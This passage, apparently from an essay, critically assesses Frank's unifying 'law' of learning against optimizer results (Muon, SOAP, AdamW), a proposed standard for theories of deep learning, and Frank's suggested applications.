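Even on equal data, Muon's success only partly supports the spectral norm. SOAP, which runs Adam in rotated coordinates, also beat AdamW in the tests by Khona and colleagues. Without its running averages, SOAP generally takes the same step as Muon, −UVᵀ, because the gradient is diagonal in the rotated coordinates. The spectral norm might therefore explain why both methods beat AdamW, but any difference between them must come from the averages.

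Bernstein and Newhouse suggest that averaging smooths the steps or makes them more robust to minibatch noise, and say its precise role may still be an open problem. The averages clearly matter for Adam, since even well-tuned sign descent with momentum does worse. The theory that has come closest to practice therefore explains little about momentum, which Frank's law at least includes as a term.

### A standard for theories of training

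In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (April 2026), Simon, Kunin and twelve colleagues set out what such a theory should achieve. They call the theory they expect "learning mechanics", by analogy with the branches of physics that study motion. The colleagues include Jeremy Cohen, who led the work on central flows.

They want the theory to start from a first-principles description of training and to make unambiguous quantitative statements about important properties of networks. Simple, repeatable measurements should support its claims, and experiments should verify every major development. They also want a single account of the training process, the network's internal representations and its final weights, though not in every detail. They prefer accurate predictions of average behavior to rigorous bounds on the worst case.

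Simon and colleagues think this standard is realistic because experiments on networks are unusually easy. A researcher can record every weight, gradient and loss value, and the update rule is known from the start. It is hard to work out what billions of interacting weights will do under that rule. Frank rewrites the rule for one step, which was the part already known.

Frank's law best meets another of their criteria, that a theory should be simple and illuminating. It falls furthest short on the one they call humility. Every branch of physics fails outside some range of conditions, and they want learning mechanics to state its own range explicitly. Frank's law has no such range because it holds for every possible update. Whitelam and colleagues' theorem on training by mutation has one, since it requires small mutations.

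These are one group's aims for its own research program, and Frank could fairly reply that he was not proposing a theory of deep learning. But the group also wants theory to be useful, for example by greatly reducing the need to tune settings. That criterion applies to Frank's law too, because he presents it as a foundation for designing new algorithms.

### What Frank hopes the law will suggest

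Frank ends his paper with three possible uses, each described in a single sentence and none tested by experiment in the paper. Computational methods for estimating curvature may help explain evolutionary dynamics. The similarity between Kalman filters and common optimizers may suggest refinements. The simple form of hierarchical learning may make it possible to add levels to standard methods.

He does not say which method a biologist should use for the first, or on what data. Aitchison had pursued the second seven years earlier, with a specific filter and an optimizer he could test.

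Frank develops the third at more length. One of his examples simplifies a 1987 model by Geoffrey Hinton and Steven Nowlan, in which an organism inherits a string of 20 bits and only one target string brings high fitness. A random string has about a one-in-a-million chance of matching the target, and near misses bring no advantage, so selection can't approach it gradually. If each organism can try random changes to its string during its lifetime, those that find the target leave more offspring, but the offspring inherit the original string.

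Learning creates a slope in fitness. For example, if each trial flips every inherited bit with probability 0.1, a string one bit closer to the target is nine times as likely to match it on a given trial (the calculation is not Frank's). In the law, the force is now the slope of fitness after learning with respect to the inherited values. Frank notes that later algorithms use the same arrangement to find good starting weights for networks. All of these methods came before the law.

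Frank's most specific proposal concerns stochastic weight averaging, which trains a network with SGD and then averages the parameters over a further stretch of training. He suggests that in difficult cases, engineers could alternate between averaging and further training instead of averaging once at the end. This would be easy to test against ordinary training with the same amount of computation.

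As of December 2026, no later work appears to have tested the law, criticized it or used it to design an optimizer. That is weak evidence against it, since the paper is only from 2025. IVON came three years after Khan and Rue's paper, and earlier versions of their rule go back to 2017.

Frank defends the law by saying that it unifies subjects that seemed unconnected and lets one field learn from another, and that defense does not depend on such results. Khan and Rue's work gives it some support, since they too began by rederiving known algorithms without claiming to explain why those algorithms succeed. Students learning natural selection, Newton's method and Adam may also find them easier to remember in one format.

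Frank clarifies the neuroscientist Karl Friston's theory of the brain, which is stated in terms of free energy, by reducing it to a plain instruction to keep adjusting your model so that it gives higher probability to what you observe, without making it needlessly complicated. The Price equation separates the improvement in fit from the penalty for complexity. Suppose two hypotheses start out equally probable, and the data have a probability of 0.8 under the first and 0.2 under the second. Raising the probability of the first hypothesis to 0.8 increases the average log-likelihood by 0.416. The penalty for departing from the prior is 0.193, so the net improvement is 0.223.

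Khan and Rue's rule improves this same net quantity, with its sign reversed. Frank splits the quantity into a gain and a cost, and says that any learning method that improves it is acceptable. Khan and Rue also derived a particular method, including an equation for the next metric, so Shen and colleagues could program it and compare it with AdamW.
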